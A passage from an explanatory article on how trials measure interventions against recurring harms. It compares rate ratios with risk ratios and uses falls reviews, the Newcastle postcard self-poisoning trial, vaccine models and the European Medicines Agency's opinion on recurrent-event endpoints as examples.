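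This last problem arises when people choose whether to have the intervention, so a new random assignment each year would avoid it. In a single long trial of a recurring harm, researchers can instead calculate the rate ratio for all events in each year of follow-up, including people who have already had an event. If that ratio is stable while the risk ratio moves towards 1, the intervention's effect has probably not worn off. The causes are much harder to separate for an infection that leaves people immune, and Halloran and colleagues called this an open challenge in 1997.

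### Consequences in an epidemic

When a harm spreads from person to person, the way protection is spread across people also affects the total number of events. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) models an epidemic in which each infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody were immune. Without a vaccine, 90% of the population is infected. Vaccinating half the population beforehand with a vaccine of 60% efficacy lowers this to 50% if the vaccine is all-or-nothing, but only to 63% if it is leaky.

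The two vaccines slow the epidemic equally at first, when few people have been exposed more than once. The difference grows later because at most 40% of people given the all-or-nothing vaccine can ever catch the disease, while repeated exposure can eventually infect anyone given the leaky one.

Lee and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing vaccine never did worse than the leaky one. Its advantage was at least 5 percentage points in about a third of the scenarios, and the largest was about 30 points. The advantage was greatest when efficacy was near 50%, the disease spread fast, and many people were vaccinated early. In a scenario based on Israel's rapid vaccination campaign of 2020–21, with 90% efficacy, 37% of people caught the disease under either assumption. In one based on the Omicron wave in Portugal, with 50% efficacy and 90% of people vaccinated, 27% caught it with all-or-nothing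 protection and 41% with leaky protection.

How protection is spread across people can also change who should be vaccinated first. Lee and colleagues modelled a population in which one group was more likely to catch the disease and the other more likely to pass it on, with enough vaccine for only one group. In some cases, it was best to vaccinate the more susceptible group if protection was all-or-nothing, and the more infectious group if it was leaky. Leaky protection is only partial, so highly susceptible people may still catch the disease after several exposures.

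Using the wrong measure of efficacy in such a model can distort its forecast. Middleton and colleagues give the example of a leaky vaccine that reduced the share of people infected by 30%, in a population where 60% had been vaccinated. A modeller who entered 30% as the protection per exposure would predict that 82% of the population would catch the disease. But to reduce the share infected by 30% over a whole epidemic, the vaccine must give about 51% protection per exposure, and with that value the model predicts 68%. According to Middleton and colleagues, many published models contain this mistake.

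### Data that can tell the patterns apart

The full distribution of events per person is the most direct evidence of how the effect is spread. The next table shows how many people in the 1,000-person example reach each number of events.

| | At least 1 event | At least 2 | At least 6 | At least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
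| C | 133 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| D | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 150 | 50 | 33 | 0 |

A has no effect on first events but prevents anyone from having a sixth. B prevents three-quarters of first events and no later ones. C reduces every column by the same proportion.

The table also gives a test for harm. If an intervention harms nobody, the number of people at or above any given event count cannot rise. Under D, the number with at least ten events rises from 0 to 50, so at least 50 people must be worse off. In a real trial, such a rise would show harm only if it were larger than chance could explain.

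These comparisons should include everyone in each group. Comparing only people who have had a first event would be misleading. Without an intervention, 25% of them have a second event, and under B all of them do, because B, like the balance classes, prevents events among people who would have had only one.

In *Vaccine Effects on Heterogeneity in Susceptibility and Implications for Population Health Management*, Langwig, Wargo and colleagues (2017) used counts of this kind to study a vaccine for rainbow trout. They exposed each fish to two strains of a virus at the same time, because a first infection would have made the fish temporarily resistant to a second. They chose a dose at which each strain should infect about half of the vaccinated fish. If the vaccine were leaky, the two infections would be independent, so 25% of fish would have neither strain, 50% would have one and 25% would have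 both. If it were all-or-nothing, half would have neither and half would have both. Among 75 vaccinated fish, 48% had neither strain, 25% had one and 27% had both, so protection was closer to all-or-nothing than to leaky. In unvaccinated fish the two infections were nearly independent, which suggests that most of the unevenness came from the vaccine rather than from existing differences between the fish.

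Researchers can seldom expose people deliberately, but they can compare people with different levels of exposure. An all-or-nothing vaccine should reduce infections by about the same proportion at every level, while a leaky one should reduce them less when exposure is heavy. *Evidence of leaky protection following COVID-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Lind, Dorion and colleagues, 2023) reports infection rates in Connecticut prisons during the Omicron wave. Among residents with no known exposure, the rate was 43% lower in vaccinated people than in unvaccinated people. The reduction was 31% when someone in the same cellblock had tested positive, and 4% when a cellmate had. The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio of 0.64 to 1.46, and the prisons' records did not allow full adjustment for differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated residents.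 But protection from an earlier infection weakened in the same way, from 64% to 39% to 11%, which makes leaky protection more plausible.

Even a full distribution does not show which people an intervention helped. If the intervention cured the 50 people with nine events and made 50 others equally prone to them, every count in the table would stay the same. Past events often predict future ones, as they did for falls in Geneva. To help identify who benefited, researchers can therefore group participants by how many events they had in the year before the trial and calculate both ratios within each group. The effect of an intervention like A would then appear among people with many past events, and that of one like B among people with few or none.

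## What trials reporting both measures found

Trials of ways to prevent falls often report both the rate of falls and the share of people who fall, and reviewers pool the two measures separately. This can lead to conclusions such as "fewer falls, but just as many people falling". A trial of sending postcards to people treated for self-poisoning led to a similar conclusion, and its published tables show how many people had each number of repeat episodes. Most of these results are compatible with an effect that was the same for everyone. In the postcard trial, a few people with many repeat episodes also strongly influenced the rate ratio.

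### Falls in care homes

*Interventions for preventing falls in older people in care facilities* (Dyer, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of 104 randomised trials with 68,964 participants, published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The table gives its results for the main interventions. Multifactorial programmes combine at least two kinds of intervention, such as exercise and changes to medication, chosen according to each resident's risks. The tailored multifactorial programmes also took account of circumstances such as dementia and involved the home's staff.

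| Intervention | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval; trials) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval; trials) | Risk ratio predicted for an equal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D | 0.63 (0.46–0.86; 5) | 0.99 (0.90–1.08; 6) | 0.82 |
| Exercise | 0.68 (0.51–0.91; 14) | 0.86 (0.75–1.00; 13) | 0.85 |
| All multifactorial programmes | 0.87 (0.68–1.12; 12) | 0.91 (0.83–1.00; 11) | 0.94 |
| Tailored multifactorial programmes | 0.61 (0.54–0.69; 7) | 0.81 (0.71–0.92; 5) | 0.80 |
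| Changes to medication | 0.92 (0.75–1.13; 13) | 0.96 (0.89–1.03; 12) | 0.97 |

The last column was calculated for comparison and does not come from the review. It applies the earlier test for an uneven effect, with a θ of about 2.4. That value is based on the mean number of falls (1.29) and the share of residents who fell (45%) in the 12 nursing homes that Lord and colleagues describe. The homes in the trials may have had more or fewer falls, so the predictions are approximate.

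Exercise reduced the rate of falls by 32% and the share of residents who fell by 14%. An equal effect on every resident would have reduced the share by about 15%, so the difference between the two figures does not show that exercise mainly helped frequent fallers. The results for tailored programmes and changes to medication are also close to what an equal effect would produce. The benefit of exercise disappeared on both measures once residents stopped, with a rate ratio of 1.02 (0.78 to 1.32) and a risk ratio of 1.06 (0.92 to 1.23) in later follow-up.

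Dyer and colleagues conclude that multifactorial programmes as a whole probably have little or no effect on the rate of falls but probably reduce the share of residents who fall. The estimated reduction is larger for the rate (13%) than for the share (9%), as is usual, but the conclusions differ because the estimate for the rate is less precise. Its confidence interval extends to a ratio of 1.12 (a 12% increase), while the interval for the share ends at 1.00 (no change).

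The estimate for the rate is less precise here largely because the trials' results for it varied widely. An estimated 89% of the variation between their rate ratios reflected real differences rather than chance, compared with 19% for their risk ratios. The programmes may have differed in quality, or a few residents who fell many times may have swung the results of individual trials. Neither explanation implies that the programmes reduced the number of people who fell without reducing the number of falls.

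The tailored programmes reduced both measures, but that result may be too favourable because the reviewers identified this subgroup partly by comparing the features of more and less successful trials.

Vitamin D is the exception in the table. If it had the same effect on everyone, the expected risk ratio would be 0.82, which lies outside the observed interval of 0.90 to 1.08. Taken at face value, these results mean that vitamin D prevented more than a third of falls but hardly changed the number of people who fell, the same pattern as with supervision in the care-home example.

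This evidence is only suggestive, because the rate ratio is uncertain. The ends of its confidence interval give predicted risk ratios of 0.69 and 0.94, and the higher one is compatible with the observed result. Saturation is a less likely explanation, because the predicted risk ratio would have reached 0.91 only if residents had averaged about five falls each and 80% of them had fallen.

The two ratios also come from different sets of trials. The rate ratio comes from five trials with 4,603 participants, and the risk ratio from six trials with 5,186 participants. At least one trial therefore contributed only to the risk ratio. If vitamin D did not work in that trial, including the trial would have moved the risk ratio towards 1 without changing the rate ratio.

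The benefit also does not appear to extend to older people in general. Residents in these trials had low vitamin D levels. SciTechDaily's *Doctors May Need To Rethink Calcium and Vitamin D Recommendations* describes a review that found little or no reduction in falls across 69 trials of calcium, vitamin D or both, with 153,902 adults.

Some trials reported only one of the measures, so the two cannot be compared. In a trial with 7,195 residents, the share who fell was 11% lower in homes that served more dairy food (risk ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.00). The trial did not report the rate of falls, so the residents who still fell may have fallen less often, as often or more often.

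### Falls among people living at home

In September 2026, Swarnalatha, Wood and colleagues updated another Cochrane review, which covers older people living at home. It includes 110 trials with 48,919 participants and separates two kinds of programme. Multifactorial programmes match the treatment to each person's risks, while multiple-component programmes give everyone the same combination, such as exercise and education. The table shows the findings compared with usual care, taken from the review's web summary, *Do multifactorial approaches (those tailored to a person's individual risk factors)*.

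| Programme | Number of falls | People falling at least once | People falling at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactorial | May be lower (29 trials) | Little or no effect (38 trials) | May be lower (17 trials) |
| Multiple-component | Little or no effect (14 trials) | May be lower (19 trials) | Very uncertain |

The two measures therefore seem to differ in opposite directions for the two kinds of programme. Multifactorial programmes resemble supervision in the care-home example, and multiple-component programmes resemble the balance classes.

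But the evidence for the second pattern is weak. In the review's conclusions, Swarnalatha and colleagues say that multiple-component programmes may have little or no effect on the risk of falling compared with usual care, which contradicts the summary. They also rate the certainty of their evidence as moderate at best.

The ratios on the same web page are older than the conclusions around them. They come from the previous edition, by Hopewell, Adedire and colleagues (2018), in *Multifactorial and multiple component interventions for preventing falls in older people*, which included only 62 trials. In that edition, multifactorial programmes had these results against usual care:

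- a rate ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.87; 19 trials)
- a risk ratio of 0.96 for falling at least once (0.90 to 1.03; 29 trials)
- a risk ratio of 0.87 for falling at least twice (0.74 to 1.03; 12 trials).

The 2018 figures allow a rough version of the test. Without a programme, 1,000 people would have had 2,317 falls in a year. About a third of older people living at home fall each year, but the share in these trials was probably higher because the participants had so many falls. For any share between a third and 60%, an equal effect would give a risk ratio of 0.92 or 0.93, which is within the observed interval.

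The same model predicts the effect on people who fall at least twice. The share of people with exactly one fall is the share with none multiplied by *m* / (1 + θ*m*), where *m* is the mean number of falls. Subtracting both shares from 1 gives the share with two or more. An equal effect would give a risk ratio between 0.86 and 0.90 for falling at least twice, and the observed ratio was 0.87.

Trials of multifactorial programmes found a clear reduction in falls, a smaller reduction in the number of repeat fallers and almost no change in the number of fallers. This pattern doesn't show that the programmes mainly help frequent fallers, because an equal effect on all participants would also produce it. If half of the participants fell without a programme, an equal effect that prevented 533 falls per 1,000 people a year would spare only about 39 of those people from falling.

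In the 2018 edition, multiple-component programmes reduced both the rate of falls (rate ratio 0.74, 0.60 to 0.91) and the share of people who fell (risk ratio 0.82, 0.74 to 0.90). But the rate ratio came from only six trials with 1,085 people in total. The new edition has 14 trials with 4,026 people, and its conclusion is that the programmes have little or no effect on the number of falls. A pooled rate ratio from a few small trials is therefore a poor basis for deciding that the two measures diverge.

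The results for the two measures again come from different sets of trials. In the 2026 edition, at least nine trials of multifactorial programmes contributed to the result for the number of people who fell but not to the result for the rate of falls. If those trials tested weaker programmes, the risk ratio would be closer to 1 even if every programme helped all its participants equally. Reviewers can avoid this problem by calculating both ratios from only the trials that report both measures, as Herbison and colleagues did for eight exercise trials.

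A small increase in falls can also be hard to detect from the share of people who fall. Swarnalatha and colleagues reported that, compared with advice or education about falls, multifactorial programmes probably increased the number of falls slightly but had little or no effect on the number of people falling. The extra falls did not necessarily happen only to people who were already falling.

### The Newcastle postcard trial

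In *Postcards from the EDge project* (2005), Carter, Clover and colleagues tested whether postcards could reduce repeat self-poisoning. Their trial included 772 people whom a hospital toxicology service in Newcastle, Australia, had treated for deliberate self-poisoning between 1998 and 2001. The researchers assigned 394 of them to usual treatment and 378 to usual treatment plus eight postcards, sent in sealed envelopes over 12 months. They used hospital records to count how often each person returned after poisoning themselves again.

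The researchers assigned people to groups before asking for consent, and asked only those in the postcard group. Seventy-six people in that group refused the postcards, while 20 in the other group received them by mistake. Everyone stayed in their original group for the analysis, which preserved the random assignment but probably made the postcards look somewhat less effective.

Over 12 months, people with usual treatment had 192 repeat episodes and people in the postcard group had 101, a rate ratio of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.87). But the share of people who had at least one repeat episode did not differ significantly between the groups. It was 17.3% (68 people) with usual treatment and 15.1% (57 people) in the postcard group, a risk ratio of 0.87 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.21, calculated from these counts).

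Those who repeated did so 2.8 times on average with usual treatment and 1.8 times in the postcard group, a ratio of 0.63. The identity linking the measures is then

**0.55 = 0.87 × 0.63**

The rate therefore fell mostly because people who repeated had fewer episodes each. Carter and colleagues wrote that the postcards reduced the number of events per person but "did not reduce the proportion of individual repeaters".

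That wording is stronger than the data allow. The interval for the risk ratio includes no effect, but it also includes a reduction of more than a third in the number of people who repeated, so it is uncertain whether the postcards affected this measure.

An equal effect on everyone would have changed the share of people who repeated only modestly. With usual treatment, people had a mean of 0.49 repeats and 17.3% repeated, which gives a very high θ of about 8.8. If the postcards had cut everyone's rate by 45%, the share repeating would have fallen from 17.3% to 12.9%, a predicted risk ratio of 0.75, which is well within the observed interval.

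The trial was too small to detect such a change reliably. Carter and colleagues had calculated that about 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 7 to 9 percentage points, but an equal effect would produce a difference of only 4.4 points. By the same method, a trial would need about 2,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

### The influence of a few people

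The counts of people who had at least one repeat, at least two, and so on give more detail. The last row again shows the counts predicted if the postcards cut everyone's rate by 45%.

| | At least 1 repeat | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment (394 people) | 68 | 30 | 20 |
| Postcards (378 people) | 57 | 23 | 8 |
| Observed risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.87 (0.63–1.21) | 0.80 (0.47–1.35) | 0.42 (0.19–0.94) |
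| Predicted risk ratio | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Most of the people with at least three repeats were women. Eighteen such women in the usual treatment group had 125 repeats in total, and six in the postcard group had 31. This difference of 94 is slightly larger than the overall difference of 91 between the groups, because all the other participants had 67 repeats with usual treatment and 70 in the postcard group.

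Carter and colleagues were surprised by this, because they had expected women with many repeats to respond poorly to such a simple intervention. The comparison groups people by how often they repeated after the trial began, which the postcards may have changed, so it is weak evidence that the postcards helped only women with many repeats. A woman who would have had five repeats without the postcards but had two with them is not counted in the group with at least three.

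For this reason, even an equal effect would appear to come almost entirely from people with many repeats. In the gamma-Poisson model with the values above, people with at least three repeats account for almost 90% of the gap between the groups. The observed result is more extreme, but the confidence intervals in the table include all three predictions. The trial is therefore consistent with both an equal effect and one concentrated among heavy repeaters, like that of intervention A in the earlier example.

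A third possibility is that, by chance, more people prone to repeated self-poisoning were in the usual-treatment group. A small imbalance would be enough. The 18 women had about seven repeats each on average. If five of them, less than 1% of the participants, had been in the postcard group instead, and the postcards had made no difference to them, the rate ratio would have been 0.88 instead of 0.55, and the risk ratio would have been 1.00.

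The confidence interval for the rate ratio comes from a regression model that allows for large differences between people, so it takes some account of this possibility. The interval makes it unlikely that chance alone explains the whole effect, but the estimate still depends heavily on 24 women. They have far less influence on the share who repeated.

Baseline data can show some imbalances between groups. In each group, 17% of people had been admitted for self-poisoning before the episode that brought them into the trial. The match is reassuring, but this percentage counts someone with one earlier admission the same as someone with ten. The median number of earlier admissions was zero in both groups, which gives no information about the few people with the most admissions.

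Women made up 74% of the usual-treatment group but only 62% of the postcard group, and in the usual-treatment group, women had almost three times as many repeats per person as men. Giving both groups the same proportion of women changes the rate ratio from 0.55 to about 0.60, so the imbalance explains only a small part of the effect.

### Two and five years later

The researchers followed the same people for longer and published the results in *Postcards from the EDge* (Carter, Clover and colleagues, 2007) and a later paper with the same main title (Carter, Clover and colleagues, 2013). Each pair of figures in the table lists usual treatment first. The risk ratios, the repeats per person who repeated and the predictions were calculated from the published counts.

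| | 12 months | 24 months | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat episodes | 192 and 101 | 310 and 145 | 484 and 252 |
| Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.55 (0.35–0.87) | 0.49 (0.33–0.73) | 0.54 (0.37–0.81) |
| Share repeating | 17.3% and 15.1% | 22.8% and 21.2% | 27.2% and 24.9% |
| Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.87 (0.63–1.21) | 0.93 (0.71–1.21) | 0.92 (0.72–1.16) |
| Repeats per person who repeated | 2.8 and 1.8 | 3.4 and 1.8 | 4.5 and 2.7 |
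| Risk ratio predicted for an equal effect | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The postcards stopped after 12 months, but the gap in total repeats continued to grow. In the second year, the usual-treatment group had 118 repeats and the postcard group had 44. Over the following three years, they had 174 and 107. Carter and colleagues suggest that some participants may have learned other ways of coping.

However, a chance imbalance at the start would also have lasted, because people prone to repeated self-poisoning often remain so. Women with at least three repeats accounted for the entire gap of 165 episodes after two years, and for 226 of the 232 after five. By then, 25 women in the usual-treatment group (6%) had had 345 of its repeat episodes (71%). The longer follow-up does not settle whether the postcards or chance in the random assignment caused the difference, because it counts more events among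 the same people.

All three observed risk ratios are closer to 1 than predicted, which is some evidence of an uneven effect. But the three results are not independent, because everyone who repeated in the first year also counts in the later columns. Each prediction is inside the corresponding confidence interval, although only just at 24 months.

Admissions to psychiatric hospitals are stronger evidence of an uneven effect, though still weak. Over five years, there were 710 admissions in the usual treatment group and 447 in the postcard group, a rate ratio of 0.66 (0.47 to 0.91). Yet the share of people admitted at least once was slightly higher in the postcard group, at 38.1% compared with 35.5%, a risk ratio of 1.07 (0.89 to 1.29). An equal effect would have produced a risk ratio of 0.87, just outside that interval. But given the uncertainty in the rate ratio, the expected value could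 be as high as 0.97, which is inside the interval.

After five years, 22 people in each group had died, including six by suicide in the usual-treatment group and five in the postcard group. These were too few suicides to tell whether the postcards prevented any.

### "Significant" and "not significant"

The Newcastle papers also compare women with men in a way that can mislead. After 12 months, the rate ratio was 0.54 for women (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.96) and 0.97 for men (0.48 to 1.98). Carter and colleagues describe the postcards as effective for women but not for men, and write in their five-year paper that the reduction in self-poisoning was limited to women.

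A significant result in one group but not in another does not show that the effect differs between them. The women's rate ratio divided by the men's is 0.56, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 1.39, so the postcards may have worked much better for women or equally well for both sexes. The researchers tested for a difference between the effects and found no significant one. They caution that they chose to compare the sexes only after seeing the main results.

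The five-year paper also groups people by whether they had been admitted for self-poisoning before the trial, which the postcards could not have changed. The rate ratio was 0.39 (0.18 to 0.81) for the 129 people with an earlier admission and 0.76 (0.49 to 1.18) for the other 643. These ratios suggest a larger effect in the first group, but the first ratio divided by the second is 0.51, with an approximate interval of 0.21 to 1.23, so the difference could again be due to chance.

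Likewise, a significant rate ratio and a non-significant risk ratio do not show that an intervention reduced events without reducing the number of people affected. It is better to compare the observed risk ratio with the predicted one. In the Newcastle trial, the two are compatible for repeat self-poisoning.

Several non-significant results also don't show that an intervention has no effect. Carter and colleagues compared their trial with other brief interventions for self-harm, including crisis cards and telephone calls. Each trial found a non-significant reduction of between 2.2 and 7.0 percentage points in the share of people who harmed themselves again. None of the other trials analysed the number of repeat episodes, so they can't show whether the large fall in episodes in Newcastle was unusual.

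### Postcard trials in New Zealand and Iran

A trial in Christchurch, New Zealand, shows how much a baseline imbalance can matter. The researchers planned to recruit 700 people who had harmed themselves, but stopped at 327 under a rule set in advance, because the group sent postcards had far fewer visits to psychiatric emergency services. They then found that this group had also had fewer episodes of self-harm in the 12 months before the trial.

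The researchers repeated the analysis, adjusting for each person's earlier episodes. According to Carter and colleagues, the evidence for fewer emergency visits then became much weaker (*P* = 0.04). If the postcards did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 4% of such trials. After the adjustment, neither the number of repeat self-harm episodes nor the share of people who harmed themselves again differed significantly between the groups.

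Stopping early made the trial harder to interpret. A trial is most likely to cross a stopping threshold when chance has favoured the intervention, and this trial's threshold depended on a count of events that a few people could strongly influence. The smaller sample also left little power to detect a real effect. Carter and colleagues call the results equivocal, which seems fair because they neither confirm the Newcastle result nor rule out a benefit.

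The Newcastle trial's main analysis did not adjust for the number of earlier episodes. Such an adjustment would show whether the rate ratio of 0.55 depends on a difference in people's histories, though it would not prove that the two groups were alike. It would be most useful if the researchers had specified it before seeing the results.

In Iran, a trial called Postcards from Persia included 2,300 people, about three times as many as the Newcastle trial. Over 12 months, both the number of suicide attempts and the share of people who attempted suicide fell, but there was no difference in self-cutting. The trial differed from Newcastle's in counting suicide attempts rather than hospital admissions for self-poisoning, and it took place in a different health system. Its results still make it less plausible that postcards only reduce the number of episodes among people who will harm themselves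 again anyway.

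## Analysing repeated events when people drop out or die

The rate ratios that trials report usually come from regression models. The models differ in which events they use and how, so they can produce very different ratios from the same data. They also need assumptions about people who leave a trial early. Death is the hardest case, because a treatment that keeps frail people alive also gives them more time to have events.

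### Six analyses of the same events

Kuramoto and colleagues illustrate several models with a person who has events on days 126, 216 and 314 of a 365-day trial. The table shows which parts of this history each model uses, and includes the two simplest analyses for comparison.

| Analysis | What it uses from this person's year | What it compares between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of proportions | One affected person | Shares of people with at least one event |
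| Time to first event | One event after 126 days, and nothing later | Rates of first events among people who have had none so far |
| Negative binomial regression | Three events in 365 days | Overall event rates |
| Andersen-Gill model | Intervals ending on days 126, 216 and 314 with an event, and on day 365 without one | Overall event rates, which may change during the trial |
| Conditional model | The same four intervals, numbered in order | Rates of a second event among people who have had one, of a third among people who have had two, and so on |
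| Marginal model | Waits of 126, 216 and 314 days from the start, and 365 days without a fourth event | Rates of reaching a first, second, third or fourth event, among everyone who has not yet reached it |

Negative binomial regression is the gamma-Poisson model described earlier, with treatment added as a predictor. The original Andersen-Gill model assumes that a person's past events do not affect their current rate. A later version, often called the robust rate model, drops this assumption and is now the usual choice.

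Kuramoto and colleagues then simulated a trial with 250 people in each group. The intervention cut the rate of first falls by 31% and the rate of later falls by 57%. The control group had 675 falls and the intervention group had 373.

| Analysis | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Comparison of proportions (202 and 228 people fell) | 0.89 (0.82–0.95) |
| Time to first fall | 0.68 (0.57–0.83) |
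| Negative binomial regression | 0.55 (0.48–0.63) |
| Robust rate model | 0.55 (0.48–0.62) |
| Conditional model, for falls 2, 3 and 4 | 0.46, 0.53 and 0.50 |
| Marginal model, for falls 2, 3 and 4 | 0.42, 0.30 and 0.20 |

The simulated effect was the same for every fall after the first, but the marginal ratios seem to show an effect that grows with each fall. This happens because a person can have a fourth fall only after having the first three, so the reductions accumulate. These ratios are useful for someone deciding whether to start treatment, because they compare everyone in the two groups from the first day.

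The conditional model shows more directly whether the effect changes after the first fall. But it compares only people who have already fallen. Those who fall despite an effective intervention tend to be more prone to falling, which pushes the ratio towards 1. This may partly explain why the conditional ratios are all above the true value of 0.43, although chance could too.

Kuramoto and colleagues recommend plotting the mean cumulative function, which is the average number of events per person up to each day, to show how many events an intervention prevents. In their trial, the average after a year was 2.7 falls in the control group and 1.5 in the intervention group, so the intervention prevented 1.2 falls per person.

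### Several events in one person

The simple Poisson model assumes that falls are independent, so it counts three falls by one person the same as one fall each by three people. But someone who has already fallen twice is probably prone to falling, so their third fall adds less information about the whole group than a fall by someone new. The model's confidence interval is therefore too narrow.

Treating repeat episodes as independent can make a confidence interval much too narrow. In the Newcastle postcard trial, the rate ratio was 0.55, and the published interval, which allowed for differences between people, ran from 0.35 to 0.87. Treating the 293 repeat episodes as independent would have given an interval of 0.43 to 0.70.

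One event can also make the next more likely. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion of clinically interpretable treatment effect measures* (2020) cites a Canadian study in which 61% of patients discharged after a hospital stay for heart failure were readmitted for it within a year.

Negative binomial regression corrects the confidence interval by estimating how much people differ (θ, the dispersion parameter) and widening the interval to match. The robust rate model instead uses robust standard errors, which leave the rate ratio unchanged but calculate its uncertainty from differences between people, not between single events. A comparison of proportions doesn't need a correction, because each person counts only once.

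Neither correction is perfect in small trials. In simulations that the agency reviewed, methods that count all events produced slightly too many false positives with 50 people per group, but not with larger groups. The analysis of first events did not have this problem with 50 people per group.

### When counting all events adds power

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Counting all events usually increases it, because later events add some information even though they are not independent. The simulations the agency reviewed assumed a two-year trial, a treatment that cut everyone's rate by 35%, and moderate differences between people (θ = 0.25). The table shows roughly how many people per group such a trial would need for 80% power, calculated from standard formulas and assuming everyone stays on treatment.

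| Events per person-year without treatment | Counting all events | Counting first events only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130 | 190 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 140 |

The advantage is larger when events are common, because first events are then a smaller share of the total. But the advantage depends on the treatment preventing later events as well as first ones. In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on 'Treatment effect measures'* (2020), staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warn that counting all events may reduce power if a drug mostly affects early ones.

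In the earlier care-home example, the confidence interval for the rate ratio, allowing for differences between residents, runs from 0.33 to 0.75 for supervision and from 0.50 to 1.38 for balance classes. A trial that compared only the rate would miss the effect of the classes, while one that compared only the share of residents who fell would miss the effect of supervision, which did not change that share. Researchers need to choose the main measure before they see the results, so the choice should depend on whose events they expect the intervention to prevent.

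### People who leave early or stop treatment

If everyone stays in a trial for the same time, negative binomial regression and the robust rate model both give the ratio of the average event counts, even if their other assumptions are wrong (Akacha, Binkowitz and colleagues, 2018, *Clinically interpretable treatment effect measures based on recurrent event endpoints*).

When people leave early, the models in effect predict the events that nobody observed. Negative binomial regression uses each person's own history, so it predicts that someone who had four falls in three months will keep falling often. The robust rate model ignores that history and predicts the same rate for that person as for similar people in their group. But it allows rates to change over time, while the standard negative binomial model assumes they stay constant. If frequent fallers leave one group more often than the other,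 negative binomial regression is probably the safer choice, provided their rates would have stayed about the same.

People can also stop treatment but remain in the trial. Researchers must then decide whether to estimate the effect of being assigned the treatment or the effect of staying on it. In the simulations above, the treatment had a rate ratio of 0.65 while people took it, but their event rates returned to normal when they stopped. The rate ratio for being assigned the treatment was therefore 0.69 or 0.70 after two years, and it would move closer to 1 in a longer trial.

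The effect of being assigned a treatment is closer to what happens in practice, but it can mislead if people switch treatments. Akacha and colleagues point out that an ineffective treatment may appear to work if many people abandon it for an effective one.

### When death stops the count

People who leave a trial may go on to have events that nobody records, but people who die can have no more. A low event count can therefore mean that someone was healthy or that they died early.

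Suppose a trial follows 100 heart-failure patients in each group for up to two years. In each group, 80 are fairly stable and 20 are frail. The treatment cuts every patient's rate of hospital stays by a third. It also keeps the frail patients alive for the full two years, whereas without it they die after six months.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stays per year for each stable patient | 0.3 | 0.2 |
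| Stays per year for each frail patient | 3 | 2 |
| Stays among stable patients | 48 | 32 |
| Stays among frail patients | 30 | 80 |
| Total stays | 78 | 112 |
| Person-years alive | 170 | 200 |
| Stays per person-year | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Average of the patients' own yearly rates | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The treatment helps everyone, yet the number of hospital stays rises by 44%. The treatment still looks harmful after dividing by the time alive (rate ratio 1.22), because frail patients contribute much more of that time in the treated group.

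The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a drug had no effect on hospital stays but caused the frail patients to die after six months instead of two years. Total stays would fall from 168 to 78. The rate ratio would be 0.55, and a report that gave only this ratio would make a deadly drug look very effective.

Averaging the patients' own rates gives each patient equal weight, however long they live. In the table, this gives a ratio of 0.67, which is the true effect on each patient's rate. But the average can be very unstable in a real trial. Someone who has one hospital stay and dies after a week has a rate of 52 stays a year, which adds as much to the average as 52 patients with one stay a year each.

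Akacha and colleagues discuss other ways to take account of deaths:

- Researchers can count a death from heart disease as one more event, but it then has no more weight than a hospital stay.
- They can estimate how many stays patients would have had if nobody had died. This depends on assumptions that the data cannot test.
- They can estimate the effect among patients who would have survived with or without the treatment. This excludes many of the sickest patients, and nobody can observe directly who belongs to the group.

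None of these methods makes it unnecessary to report deaths separately.

### The European Medicines Agency's opinion

In January 2018, Akacha and colleagues asked the European Medicines Agency to endorse measures based on all events. They argued that such measures can be clinically meaningful and use the data more efficiently than measures based on first events. Their main example was chronic heart failure, for which trials usually measure the time until a first hospital stay or death. They proposed instead counting either hospital stays for heart failure or those stays plus deaths from cardiovascular disease, and dividing the count by the time patients were alive.

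The agency accepted the argument for conditions in which deaths during a trial are rare. Trials for several of these conditions already count all events, such as relapses in multiple sclerosis and flare-ups of asthma. The agency also supported counting repeated heart-failure events in early trials and in rare diseases.

But it did not accept the proposed rate of hospital stays as a suitable measure for conditions in which many patients die. One reason was that the result depends on survival. In simulations where the treatment cut each patient's rate of hospital stays by 30%, the rate ratio was 0.78 if the treatment also reduced cardiovascular deaths, 0.72 if it had no effect on them, and 0.69 if it increased them. The middle figure is 0.72 rather than 0.70 because some patients also stopped treatment.

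Differences in survival can also create false positives. In simulations of a treatment that had no effect on hospital stays but cut the rate of cardiovascular deaths by 40%, the robust rate model gave a significant effect on stays in 25% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. Most of these results wrongly favoured the control treatment. Analysing only first hospital stays lowered the false-positive rate, but only to 12%.

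The agency said that adding deaths to hospital stays had no clear clinical meaning, because one death counted the same as one stay. It preferred to average patients' own rates, but acknowledged that this would be less precise and that the applicants knew of no established method for it. It would consider the usual models only where there was already good evidence that a treatment does not increase deaths.

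Another concern was that more efficient measures would lead to smaller trials, which might miss an increase in deaths. In a trial of digoxin with 6,800 patients, the drug reduced the share of patients hospitalised for heart failure from 34.7% to 26.8% but had no clear effect on deaths. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase in deaths of more than 7%. In a trial of xamoterol with 516 patients, the drug relieved breathlessness, but 9.1% of treated patients died, compared with 3.7% of the others.

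### Responses to the opinion

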